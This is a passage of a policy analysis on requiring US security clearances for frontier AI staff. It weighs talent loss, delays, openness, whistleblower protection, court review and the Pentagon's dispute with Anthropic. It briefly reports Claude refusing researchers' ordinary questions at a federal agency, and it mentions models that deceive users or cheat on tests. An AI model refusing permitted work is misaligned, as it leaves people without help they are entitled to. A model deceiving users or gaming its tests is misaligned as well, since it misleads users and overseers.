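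DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* sets out the procedure. The contractor must first obtain either an export licence from the State Department or a written decision that the information may be disclosed to the person. The official responsible for the contract must then endorse the application, and the contractor needs an approved technology control plan. The applicant then goes through the same investigation as someone seeking a Top Secret clearance, but the authorisation covers nothing above Secret and ends with the project.

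If officials classified model weights as Top Secret, no Limited Access Authorization (LAA) could cover them. If they chose Secret, a British researcher might get an LAA, but a Chinese citizen almost certainly would not, because the government would be very unlikely to agree to release the weights to China. The requirement that applicants have rare skills is also easier to meet for a single specialist in a weapons programme than for a company's hundreds of foreign engineers, many of whom have similar skills.

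Offices abroad would also be a problem. According to the eCFR, a company must be located in the United States to qualify for classified work, and Google DeepMind is headquartered in London.

### How many researchers are foreign

The most quoted figure comes from *Voices of Innovation*, a 2023 study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It found that 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. China was the largest source, with 50 researchers, followed by India with 14, the United Kingdom with 10 and Taiwan with 9.

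A clearance rule would not exclude all of these people. The study recorded where they were born or educated, not their citizenship, and some have presumably become Americans. CSET also found that 87 per cent of the foreign-born or foreign-educated group were still at US institutions in September 2022, so many had settled in the country. The study covered researchers who stood out for their publications and citations, many of them at universities, and the engineers who run a company's training systems may have quite different backgrounds.

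MacroPolo, a think tank of the Paulson Institute, produced the other widely used figures. According to VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI*, MacroPolo looked at researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019 and 2022. Among top researchers working in the United States, the share with a first degree from a Chinese university rose from 27 per cent in 2019 to 38 per cent in 2022, when 37 per cent had American first degrees. Just Security also gives 38 per cent, but dates it to 2024, adds other conferences and does not limit it to people working in the United States. The earlier date and narrower group are probably right, because Brookings' *US Security and Immigration Policies Threaten Its AI Leadership* reports that 47 per cent of top researchers worldwide in 2022 were educated in China.

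Just Security also reports that 72 per cent of China-educated AI researchers now work in the United States. MacroPolo's *US AI research landscape* gives the same figure and places 59 per cent of all top researchers there. These figures do not fit the others. If China educated 47 per cent of the world's top researchers and 72 per cent of them had moved to America, China-educated researchers would make up about 57 per cent of the top researchers there, not 38 per cent. The numbers must come from different samples or years, so the 72 per cent figure is best left out of any estimate.

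The country where someone earned their first degree is also only a rough guide to their nationality. Brookings gives the example of Ricky Wang, who worked on OpenAI's video model Sora. He grew up in China but earned his first degree at Berkeley, so MacroPolo's method would count him as American talent.

The most important number for a clearance rule is the share of non-citizens at each frontier company, but Just Security noted in July 2026 that company-level figures are not public. Harris and Harris include an anonymous estimate that well over half of frontier researchers were born abroad, but it does not cover citizenship. A government that wanted to introduce a requirement could first ask the companies for these figures.

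### Citizens who might fail or refuse to apply

Drug use could exclude some Americans. Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching materials, calls it a key screening factor in clearance decisions. Many AI companies have their headquarters in California, where state law allows adults to use cannabis recreationally but federal law does not. A researcher who stopped long ago, or who promises in writing to abstain, may still get a clearance, but one who intends to keep using drugs probably will not.

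Family abroad is likely to matter more. A researcher born in Shanghai who became a US citizen ten years ago can apply, but if her parents still live in China, an adjudicator has to consider whether the Chinese government could pressure her through them. Under SEAD 4 she can answer this concern, for example by showing that her ties to the United States are much stronger, but she will still find it harder to get a clearance than a colleague with no family abroad. The 98 per cent approval rate covers everyone who applies, and the rate for people with close family in China may be much lower.

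Others would qualify but not want to apply. Executive Order 12968 requires cleared employees to consent to government access to their financial and foreign travel records while they hold a clearance and for three years afterwards. Investigators can use this consent only in certain circumstances, such as when there are signs of unexplained wealth. Unlike a defence engineer, an AI researcher who joined a company to build a chatbot did not expect this when she chose her career, and she can easily find well-paid work elsewhere.

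### Waiting times and prices

Contractor staff wait an average of about six and a half months for a Secret clearance and eight months for Top Secret, according to the latest figures DCSA gave NISPPAC, as reported by ClearanceJobs. DCSA (2025) set the prices below, which include adjudication, for Defense Department cases from October 2026.

| | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
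| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total wait | 197 days | 243 days |
| Price | $735 | $6,240 |

DCSA bills government agencies for background investigations. It adds $990 if investigators have to make inquiries abroad, which they often would for AI researchers. Continuous vetting costs $94.80 a year. These are trivial sums for a frontier AI company, even if a new law made the company pay them.

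It is hard to tell whether waits are getting longer. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret earlier in the fiscal year, but those figures left out the slowest 10 per cent of cases, which the newer figures include. The Performance Accountability Council reports that Top Secret investigations now take 60 days, down from 157, but that figure also leaves out the slowest cases and covers just one stage of the process. ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) points out that government-wide averages include a very large number of military recruits, so they are a poor guide to how long a contractor's employee will wait. Over the longer period from fiscal year 2022 to 2025, GAO, the congressional auditor, found that average waits for a first Top Secret clearance grew.

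DCSA's queue of pending investigations grew from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year, according to the Performance Accountability Council. At the March meeting of NISPPAC, an official described an adjudication backlog of 3,000 Top Secret-level cases and 9,000 Secret-level ones. If five AI companies each submitted 600 Top Secret applications, they would add only 2 per cent to the investigations queue but could double the Top Secret-level adjudication backlog.

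Getting secure facilities approved could take longer than clearing staff. An industry member told NISPPAC that government approval takes 12 to 18 months. If a company's model weights became classified, its engineers might receive clearances before they had an approved place to work on the weights.

### Hiring at the speed of the AI industry

California does not enforce most noncompete agreements, so AI researchers there can change jobs quickly. Over a few weeks in the summer of 2025, Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for its new superintelligence lab. According to press reports, at least two of them returned to OpenAI within a month. If they had needed Top Secret clearances, they would have left before the average investigation was half finished. Little systematic public data exists on how long frontier researchers stay in their jobs, so these cases may be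 extreme.

Companies could not avoid the wait by clearing promising people in advance, because federal regulations (eCFR) forbid contractors to build up "a cache of cleared employees". They can, however, start the clearance process once a candidate has accepted a written job offer. Citizens can also get temporary access, normally for up to a year, if nothing in their record raises doubts.

The delay mostly affects people who have never held a clearance. When a cleared person moves to another organisation under the Defense Department, approval takes about two days, according to the Performance Accountability Council. An engineer could therefore move between two cleared AI companies almost as easily as she does now, unless continuous vetting had raised an alert about her. ClearanceJobs reports that contractors complained to DCSA that an unresolved alert can block such a move and that nobody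 can tell them how long it will take to resolve.

A requirement could strengthen the largest companies. They can give a new recruit other work for the eight months she waits for a clearance, while a start-up with 20 employees may have none. Mitch and colleagues warn more generally that overly strict security rules could create barriers for small firms.

### How scientists responded to the China Initiative

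Researchers who could get a clearance might still leave if they felt the government distrusted them. The best evidence on this comes from the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against Chinese economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. In several of its best-known cases, prosecutors accused professors of hiding ties to China, not of spying, and some of these cases collapsed.

*Caught in the Crossfire*, a 2023 study by Yu Xie and colleagues, used a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Some 72 per cent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and about six in ten had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had won federal grants, 45 per cent said they now avoided applying for them.

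The survey probably overstates how common these feelings were, because an advocacy group for Asian American scholars ran it and people who were worried had more reason to respond. Those who thought about leaving also may not have left. The study did find, from the addresses on scientific papers, that more scientists of Chinese descent left American institutions after the initiative began, but the pandemic began in the same period. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that travel bans and a shortage of flights discouraged Chinese researchers from coming or returning to the United States. Several of its interviewees also described customs officials confiscating and searching their electronic devices or those of researchers they knew, so both suspicion and the pandemic may have contributed.

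A clearance process would be fairer than a surprise prosecution because applicants would know the rules and could challenge a refusal. AI companies also pay far more than universities, which gives people a strong reason to stay. The survey is therefore better evidence that suspicion causes fear than it is of how many engineers would leave an AI company.

Reactions to the June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's foreign staff are less informative. Just Security cites a report that the restriction revived fears across the industry of a crackdown on foreign talent. RUSI argues that the episode encouraged other countries to develop their own frontier models, which could in time give displaced researchers somewhere else to work. Neither presents evidence that researchers resigned. The restriction ended within three weeks, too soon for most people to find a job and move abroad. The absence of a visible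 exodus therefore doesn't show that a permanent rule would be harmless.

### Two worked cases

The talent and time lost to a clearance requirement would depend mainly on how many people it covers. A hypothetical company with 1,000 research staff would need Top Secret clearances for all of them under a broad requirement, but for only 50 under one limited to people who can move raw weights or disable safeguards.

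In both cases, the assumptions are that 40 per cent of the staff are not US citizens, nobody gets an LAA, and half of the applicants need inquiries abroad. The 2 per cent refusal rate, the 243-day wait and the prices come from the published figures. In the narrow case, the company fills the vacant posts with citizens from its other research staff.

| | All 1,000 research staff | Only the 50 most sensitive posts |
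|---|---|---|
| Non-citizens who lose access | 400 | 20 |
| Citizens who apply | 600 | 51 |
| Applicants refused | 12 | 1 |
| People cleared | 588 | 50 |
| Total waiting time | About 400 person-years | About 34 person-years |
| Government fees in the first year | About $4.1 million | About $350,000 |

The company loses 412 of its 1,000 researchers under the broad requirement. Under the narrow one, 21 people lose one kind of access but can keep doing research. The company still fills all 50 sensitive posts, because it has hundreds of other citizens to choose from.

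The number of people who would lose access in the broad case depends heavily on the share of non-citizens. It would be 216 if that share were 20 per cent and 608 if it were 60 per cent. Refusals have a much smaller effect. Even if 10 per cent of citizens were refused clearance, 60 people in the base case would lose access that way, compared with 400 through the citizenship rule.

Lost work would cost the company far more than fees. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year and does half her usual work while she waits, 400 person-years of waiting would waste about $100 million, roughly 25 times the fees. Early access would reduce this loss. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 per cent of people undergoing government vetting can start work before the final decision. If 80 per cent of the company's applicants could start after 45 days, the total wait would fall to about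 140 person-years. But they would then be handling the weights before investigators had finished, which weakens the reason for the requirement.

In the narrow case, a company could avoid most of the delay by letting the current 50 people keep their access until cleared replacements were ready. It would need some transition like this anyway, because otherwise nobody could move the weights for eight months.

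Supporters of a broad requirement can fairly object that the narrow one protects less. The other 950 researchers would still know how the company trains its models and could explain those methods to a competitor from memory. If the methods are as valuable as Aschenbrenner thinks, clearing only the 50 people who can move weights leaves much of the value unprotected. The broad requirement would stop the 400 excluded researchers from learning new secrets, but some of them would move to other companies or countries, where they would be more likely to use the methods they already know.

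### Excluding rival nationals or judging individuals

A government could drop the citizenship rule and bar only nationals of rival states such as China. Labs would lose far fewer staff than under a clearance requirement, since British, Canadian and Indian researchers could stay.

The best argument for such a bar is that investigators cannot properly check someone who has lived mostly in China. They cannot search Chinese police records or interview her old neighbours without alerting the authorities there. She may be honest, but the Chinese state could threaten her parents next year, and a review of her past would find nothing wrong because that has not happened yet. Chinese law also requires citizens to support the country's intelligence work. Supporters say that if one stolen model could change the military balance, the government should not have to wait for evidence against an individual.

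Just Security argues for judging people by their contacts and conduct, with the closest scrutiny for the few who can move model weights or disable safeguards. It accepts that Chinese nationals would have to stay out of certain work, such as tests designed to produce weapons-related information, but they could otherwise keep working with frontier models.

The strongest argument against barring Chinese-born researchers is that talent is a source of security. China is the main alternative destination for these researchers, and it recruits them through programmes such as Qiming. ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI* (2025) calls the contest for talent largely zero-sum, because each Chinese-born researcher who comes to the United States is one fewer for China. That is slightly too simple, because some would otherwise go to Britain or Canada, and China still benefits from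 a researcher in California who passes secrets to Beijing. But most don't pass secrets, and a ban would lead some of them to work for Chinese companies.

Barring staff by nationality would also miss many insider threats. A ban on Chinese nationals would have excluded Linwei Ding, but not the Saudi engineer arrested at OpenAI or any American.

Under the defence trade rules that Just Security uses as a model, reviewers check for regular travel to certain countries and continuing contact with their nationals. Anyone who visits her parents in Chengdu every year has both. If reviewers judging contacts treat ordinary family life as a warning sign, they will still exclude most Chinese researchers, but more slowly and at greater expense. To avoid this, they would have to distinguish contact with family from contact with intelligence officers, and accept the risk that an officer might approach the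 family.

The better choice depends on how many posts the bar covers. Suppose that 16 per cent of 1,000 researchers are nationals of rival states and that 2 per cent of those nationals would give in to pressure. Both percentages are invented. A bar covering all 1,000 researchers would exclude 160 people to stop about three. A bar covering only the 50 most sensitive posts would move eight people to other work and remove a roughly 15 per cent chance that at least one of them would give in.

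The small bar is defensible, though still unfair to the eight, who have done nothing wrong. The large bar is much harder to justify, because the company would lose 157 people who were no threat. Individual checks and tighter access limits would probably protect the company better than the large bar, since they also apply to the other 840 researchers.

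## What a clearance requirement would cost in openness

Researchers who got a clearance would have to accept limits on what they could say and to whom. Most of these limits protect classified information, so they would matter far more if the government classified model weights or training methods than if it only required clearances for the people handling them.

| Limit | What a clearance holder must do | Would it apply if the AI work stayed unclassified? |
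|---|---|---|
| Lifelong nondisclosure | Keep classified information from anyone not authorised to have it | Only to government secrets she had seen |
| Review before publication | Submit certain writing to officials first | Mostly no, unless she has intelligence access and writes about related subjects |
| Reporting of contacts | Report foreign travel, close foreign ties and journalists who ask for secrets | Yes |
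| Separation from colleagues | Discuss secrets only with cleared people who need them | No |

Clearance holders sign a nondisclosure agreement, SF-312. It requires them to ask before revealing information if they are unsure whether it is classified, but not to submit everything they write for government review. People with access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI), a category used mostly for intelligence, sign a second agreement and must submit anything they write that relates to those subjects.

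The former CIA officer Frank Snepp broke a similar promise when he published a memoir about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. For the purposes of the case, the government accepted that the memoir revealed nothing classified. The Supreme Court still ruled in 1980 that the government could take everything he earned from the book.

Companies with classified contracts also cannot publish even unclassified information about those contracts until officials have reviewed it. An AI company that adapted its main model for an intelligence agency might therefore need permission to publish a safety finding about the adapted version, though not about the version it sells to the public.

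The duty to report foreign contacts comes with the clearance, whatever the holder works on. A researcher would have to report a close friendship with a co-author in Toronto, but not everyone she met at a conference. The rule does not forbid the friendship, but it could make people more cautious in a field where so many of the best researchers are foreign.

### Safety research and outside evaluators

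Safety researchers publish partly so that others can find their mistakes and use what works. Suppose a company discovers a training method that makes models less likely to deceive users. The company can publish the method, and a competitor can try it the same week, unless officials classify it. In that case, uncleared researchers at other companies cannot use it, and neither can anyone in China, although Americans would also benefit if Chinese models deceived people less.

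Officials could exempt safety findings from secrecy, as they have with nuclear weapons. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, publicly described the electronic locks that the United States was putting on its bombs, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. But an official has to approve each exemption, and AI safety findings can be hard to separate from secret information. For example, a paper on how a model learned to cheat on its tests may have to explain how the company trained it.

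A clearance requirement would also make it harder for outside evaluators to get access to models. In November 2024 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes published joint tests they had run on an Anthropic model before its release. The British testers did not need American clearances, but if the model had been classified, their access would have depended on an agreement between the two governments. A small private evaluator would have needed an agency to sponsor it, and probably a secure room it could not afford.

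A narrower requirement that covered only people who can copy a model's weights would do much less damage to openness. It would not affect the many evaluators who test a model by sending it text and reading the replies.

The government can also keep AI testing secret without requiring clearances. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details of a new federal process for advanced AI remained confidential. Clearances would add to that secrecy if evaluators had to sign agreements not to publish their findings. Cleared evaluators would also be in a weak position to criticise the government's use of a model, because the government could withdraw their clearances.

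### Staff who want to warn the public

SB 53, a California law signed in September 2025, would protect an engineer in the state who reported that her company had released a model despite internal tests showing it could help someone kill hundreds of people. The protection applies if her job includes assessing such risks and she reports the danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. She can sue if the company punishes her.

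The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect a wider group of staff who report to regulators, to Congress or inside the company. Employers could not make them sign these rights away. The European Union's general whistleblower directive was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026.

If the test results were classified, the engineer could not simply send them to the state attorney general, because a state law cannot authorise anyone to receive federal secrets. She would have to take them to someone cleared to see them, such as an agency's inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee. They could read the full evidence, which a state official or a journalist could not, but they answer to the federal government, which might be the model's main customer.

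Cleared workers do have legal protection. Since 2014, a federal law has barred agencies from revoking a clearance in retaliation for a lawful disclosure. Another law protects defence contractors' staff who tell Congress or certain officials about a substantial danger to public health or safety.

The whistleblower protections for contractors and for clearance holders both have gaps that matter for AI companies. The contractor law covers wrongdoing and dangers connected with a government contract, so it might not help an engineer whose company has no such contract. Someone who loses her clearance in retaliation can complain to an inspector general and then to a review panel, but she cannot challenge the merits of the decision in court. A new clearance requirement would need its own whistleblower rules, or it could leave staff with less protection than SB 53 gives them now.

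None of these laws does much to protect an engineer who gives confidential documents to the press. If the documents contain only company secrets, she may lose her job, be sued, and in some cases be charged with stealing trade secrets. But if they are classified, she can go to prison for revealing them, even if she took no money and helped no foreign government.

A clearance requirement could discourage an engineer from warning the public even when nothing she would disclose is classified. Guideline K of SEAD 4 covers proprietary information, so an adjudicator could count a disclosure to a newspaper against her. At present, if she loses her job for speaking out, she can apply to a competitor. If every frontier company required a clearance, losing hers could bar her from working at any of them.

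### How far courts review a denial

The leading case on who controls clearances concerned Thomas Egan, a labourer at a Navy base in Washington state that maintained Trident submarines. The Navy refused him a clearance because of convictions for assault and illegal gun possession, two earlier convictions he had not disclosed, and a history of drinking problems. Every job at the base was sensitive, so he could not move to another one, and the Navy dismissed him.

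Egan appealed to the board that hears federal employees' complaints. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, Blackmun (1988) ruled for the Supreme Court's majority that the board could check whether the Navy had followed the required procedure, but not whether it was right to deny Egan a clearance. He reasoned that a clearance decision is a prediction about someone's future behaviour, which outsiders without the relevant expertise cannot sensibly second-guess. He added that officials may refuse a clearance for reasons unrelated to conduct, such as close relatives in a hostile country, and should "err, if they must, on the side of denials".

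The executive branch often cites *Egan* as giving the president unlimited control over clearances. Fisher (2009) argues in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a paper for the Law Library of Congress, that this reading is too broad, because the original question was what Congress had intended in a statute. Blackmun wrote that courts are reluctant to intervene "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Congress could therefore let AI staff challenge a clearance refusal in court.

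Courts' power is less clear when an applicant says the refusal violated her constitutional rights. A few months after *Egan*, the Supreme Court allowed a former CIA employee to bring constitutional claims against the agency, which had dismissed him after he disclosed that he was gay. That case concerned a dismissal, however, and lower courts have been wary of applying it to clearances. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights* describes a petition in which Mahmoud Hegab asked the Supreme Court to settle the matter. Hegab had lost his clearance at a government mapping agency and blamed prejudice about his wife's Muslim background. The Court declined to hear his case.

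*Security-Clearance Decisions and Constitutional Rights*, a Yale Law Journal essay, says it is practically impossible to get a court to review the merits of an individual clearance decision. The federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many of these disputes, had never entertained such a challenge when the essay appeared, though several of its judges seemed open to reconsidering or clarifying the rules.

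After *Greene v. McElroy*, contractors' staff gained the right to be told why they were denied a clearance and to contest the decision at a hearing. That right is valuable, and some people win. But the judges work for the Defense Department, and a later administration could rewrite the executive order that provides for the hearings.

### Oppenheimer and the revocations of 2025

The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs and later advised the Atomic Energy Commission. Officials knew when they cleared him that he had many communist friends and relatives. He had also lied to security officers about being approached on behalf of the Soviet Union, and his opposition to a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb had made him powerful enemies.

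In 1954 a three-man board held a closed hearing on J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance. His chief lawyer had no clearance and had to leave the room when the discussion turned to secrets. The FBI had been listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. The board found him loyal but voted 2–1 against restoring his access, partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission upheld the result 4–1, about a day before his consulting contract was due to expire. Its majority based the decision on his character and associations and denied that his opinions about the bomb had counted.

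In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision, saying that the Commission had used a flawed process that broke its own rules.

Oppenheimer's lies to security officers would worry an adjudicator today, so he was not simply punished for his opinions. If frontier AI staff needed clearances, a record like his would give officials a respectable reason to remove someone whose advice they disliked. A senior researcher who argued against a military AI project might also have an old friend in Beijing or a careless answer on a form. If she lost her clearance, nobody outside could easily tell whether the cause was her record or her advice.

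The motives for the 2025 revocations were more open. On his first day back in office, President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of about 50 former officials, most of whom had signed a 2020 letter about emails from a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son. Chris Krebs had led CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, during the 2020 election and had refused to support Trump's false claim that the Democrats stole it. In April, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Addresses Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship* (2025), Trump revoked Krebs's clearance and suspended those of people at organisations associated with him, including his employer, the security company SentinelOne.

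Nobody had accused those colleagues of anything. The suspension was to last while officials reviewed whether their clearances served the national interest, although officials usually investigate before suspending a clearance. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Addresses Risks Associated with Miles Taylor* (2025) describes a similar order against another critic, a former homeland security official, that also covered people at the University of Pennsylvania.

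The order had little direct effect on SentinelOne. Fewer than ten of its employees had clearances, according to a company statement in Zero Day's *Trump Signs Memorandum Revoking Security Clearance of Former CISA Director Chris Krebs*. Krebs resigned a week after the order and said he would fight it himself. A frontier AI company under a broad clearance requirement might have hundreds of cleared researchers, and a similar order could stop most of its work.

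Many other security firms depend on government work and cleared staff, so they had reason to keep quiet about the order. Reuters' *Cybersecurity industry falls silent as Trump turns ire on SentinelOne* (2025) found that the industry said very little in public. This silence is weak evidence of fear, since companies often avoid political arguments.

Courts have intervened in at least one case. Trump also revoked the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, and in December 2025 a federal judge in Washington blocked that revocation while Zaid's lawsuit continued. The judge distinguished an order that singled out a critic, with no individual security review, from the expert predictions that *Egan* protects. The ruling was preliminary, from one trial judge, and came nine months after the revocation.

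### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic has already fought the government over whether officials can trust it. Its head, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Defense Department.) Anthropic's terms already included the limits on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance that the two sides later fought over.

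In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California used emails, sworn statements and the government's own files to reconstruct what followed. While those two limits were in force, DCSA vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then granted it a Top Secret facility clearance. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two.

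On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply the models without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do business with the company. On 4 March, a senior Pentagon official was still exchanging contract drafts with Amodei and wrote that they were "very close".

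In August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The formal case against the company rested on a four-page memorandum. By then the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation under a different law. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions but held that this law did not require a bad motive (Huamani, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). It was enough that Anthropic could design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary. The court also rejected the retaliation claim (Military Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

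The two courts also interpreted some of the same evidence differently. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court relied partly on an incident in which Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Lin described what appears to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

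Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because, since 2018, the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

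#### What clearances would have added

None of the measures of February and March stopped Anthropic from training models or selling them to ordinary customers. If its researchers had needed clearances to do their jobs, the government could have suspended those clearances and halted the company's work. The order against SentinelOne's staff shows that a president may be willing to suspend people's clearances because of where they work.

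Anthropic would also have had a harder time in court if the dispute had been over clearances. The procurement laws define a supply-chain risk and set out steps for declaring one, so Lin could compare the evidence with the definition. In a clearance case, the main question is whether an official trusts someone, and under *Egan* courts mostly leave that judgment to the official. Lin rejected distrust as a basis for punishing Anthropic, but it is an ordinary reason to refuse a clearance.

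The power to suspend clearances might have its greatest effect without anyone using it. In Lin's case, 38 people working at major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about AI's dangers. Staff from OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. They might have hesitated if the official they were criticising could suspend their clearances, and their employers might have asked them not to sign.

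There are reasons not to exaggerate the threat. The government wanted to use Anthropic's newer models even while it was fighting the company, so it had a strong reason not to stop the work. It can already hurt a company by other means, as it did in June when it used export law to cut off Anthropic's foreign staff. A judge who saw obvious retaliation might also follow the Zaid ruling, but the company could lose many of its best researchers while it waited.

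### Which costs the replies answer

Supporters of clearances can point out that frontier companies already keep most of their work secret. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training method when it released the model in 2023. Until May 2024, it threatened in its exit agreements to take away departing employees' shares if they criticised the company. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI dismissed him partly for giving three outside researchers a document about preparing for AGI.

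A clearance requirement would probably block few papers on how to build more capable models, because companies publish few of those anyway. It could block much more safety research, which they still publish fairly often. Companies can also lift secrecy rules they set themselves. OpenAI dropped its terms for departing staff after a public outcry, but it could not have released them from a duty to protect classified information.

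Another reply is that clearances let the government share warnings about threats, which is why Anthropic asked for faster ones. Sharing warnings doesn't reduce the loss of openness, though, and the government could provide most of this benefit by clearing only a few security staff, which would leave researchers free to publish.

The most convincing reply is that the government can vet people without classifying their work. Under the tailored investigations that Mitch and colleagues describe, a researcher would not receive government secrets, so she would not have to sign SF-312 or submit her papers for review. She could still talk to uncleared colleagues and report a danger to California's attorney general. This kind of vetting would avoid nearly all the harm to publication and safety research, and most of the harm to whistleblowers.

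Keeping a company's work unclassified does not by itself limit the government's power over who may work there. If an official makes the final decision, he can still exclude a critic. Congress could prevent much of this by leaving the decision to the company, as the rules for nuclear plants do. If lawmakers thought the stakes too high for that, they could require a written finding about each person, forbid suspensions that cover everyone at a firm, and let rejected employees appeal to a court with access to the full file.
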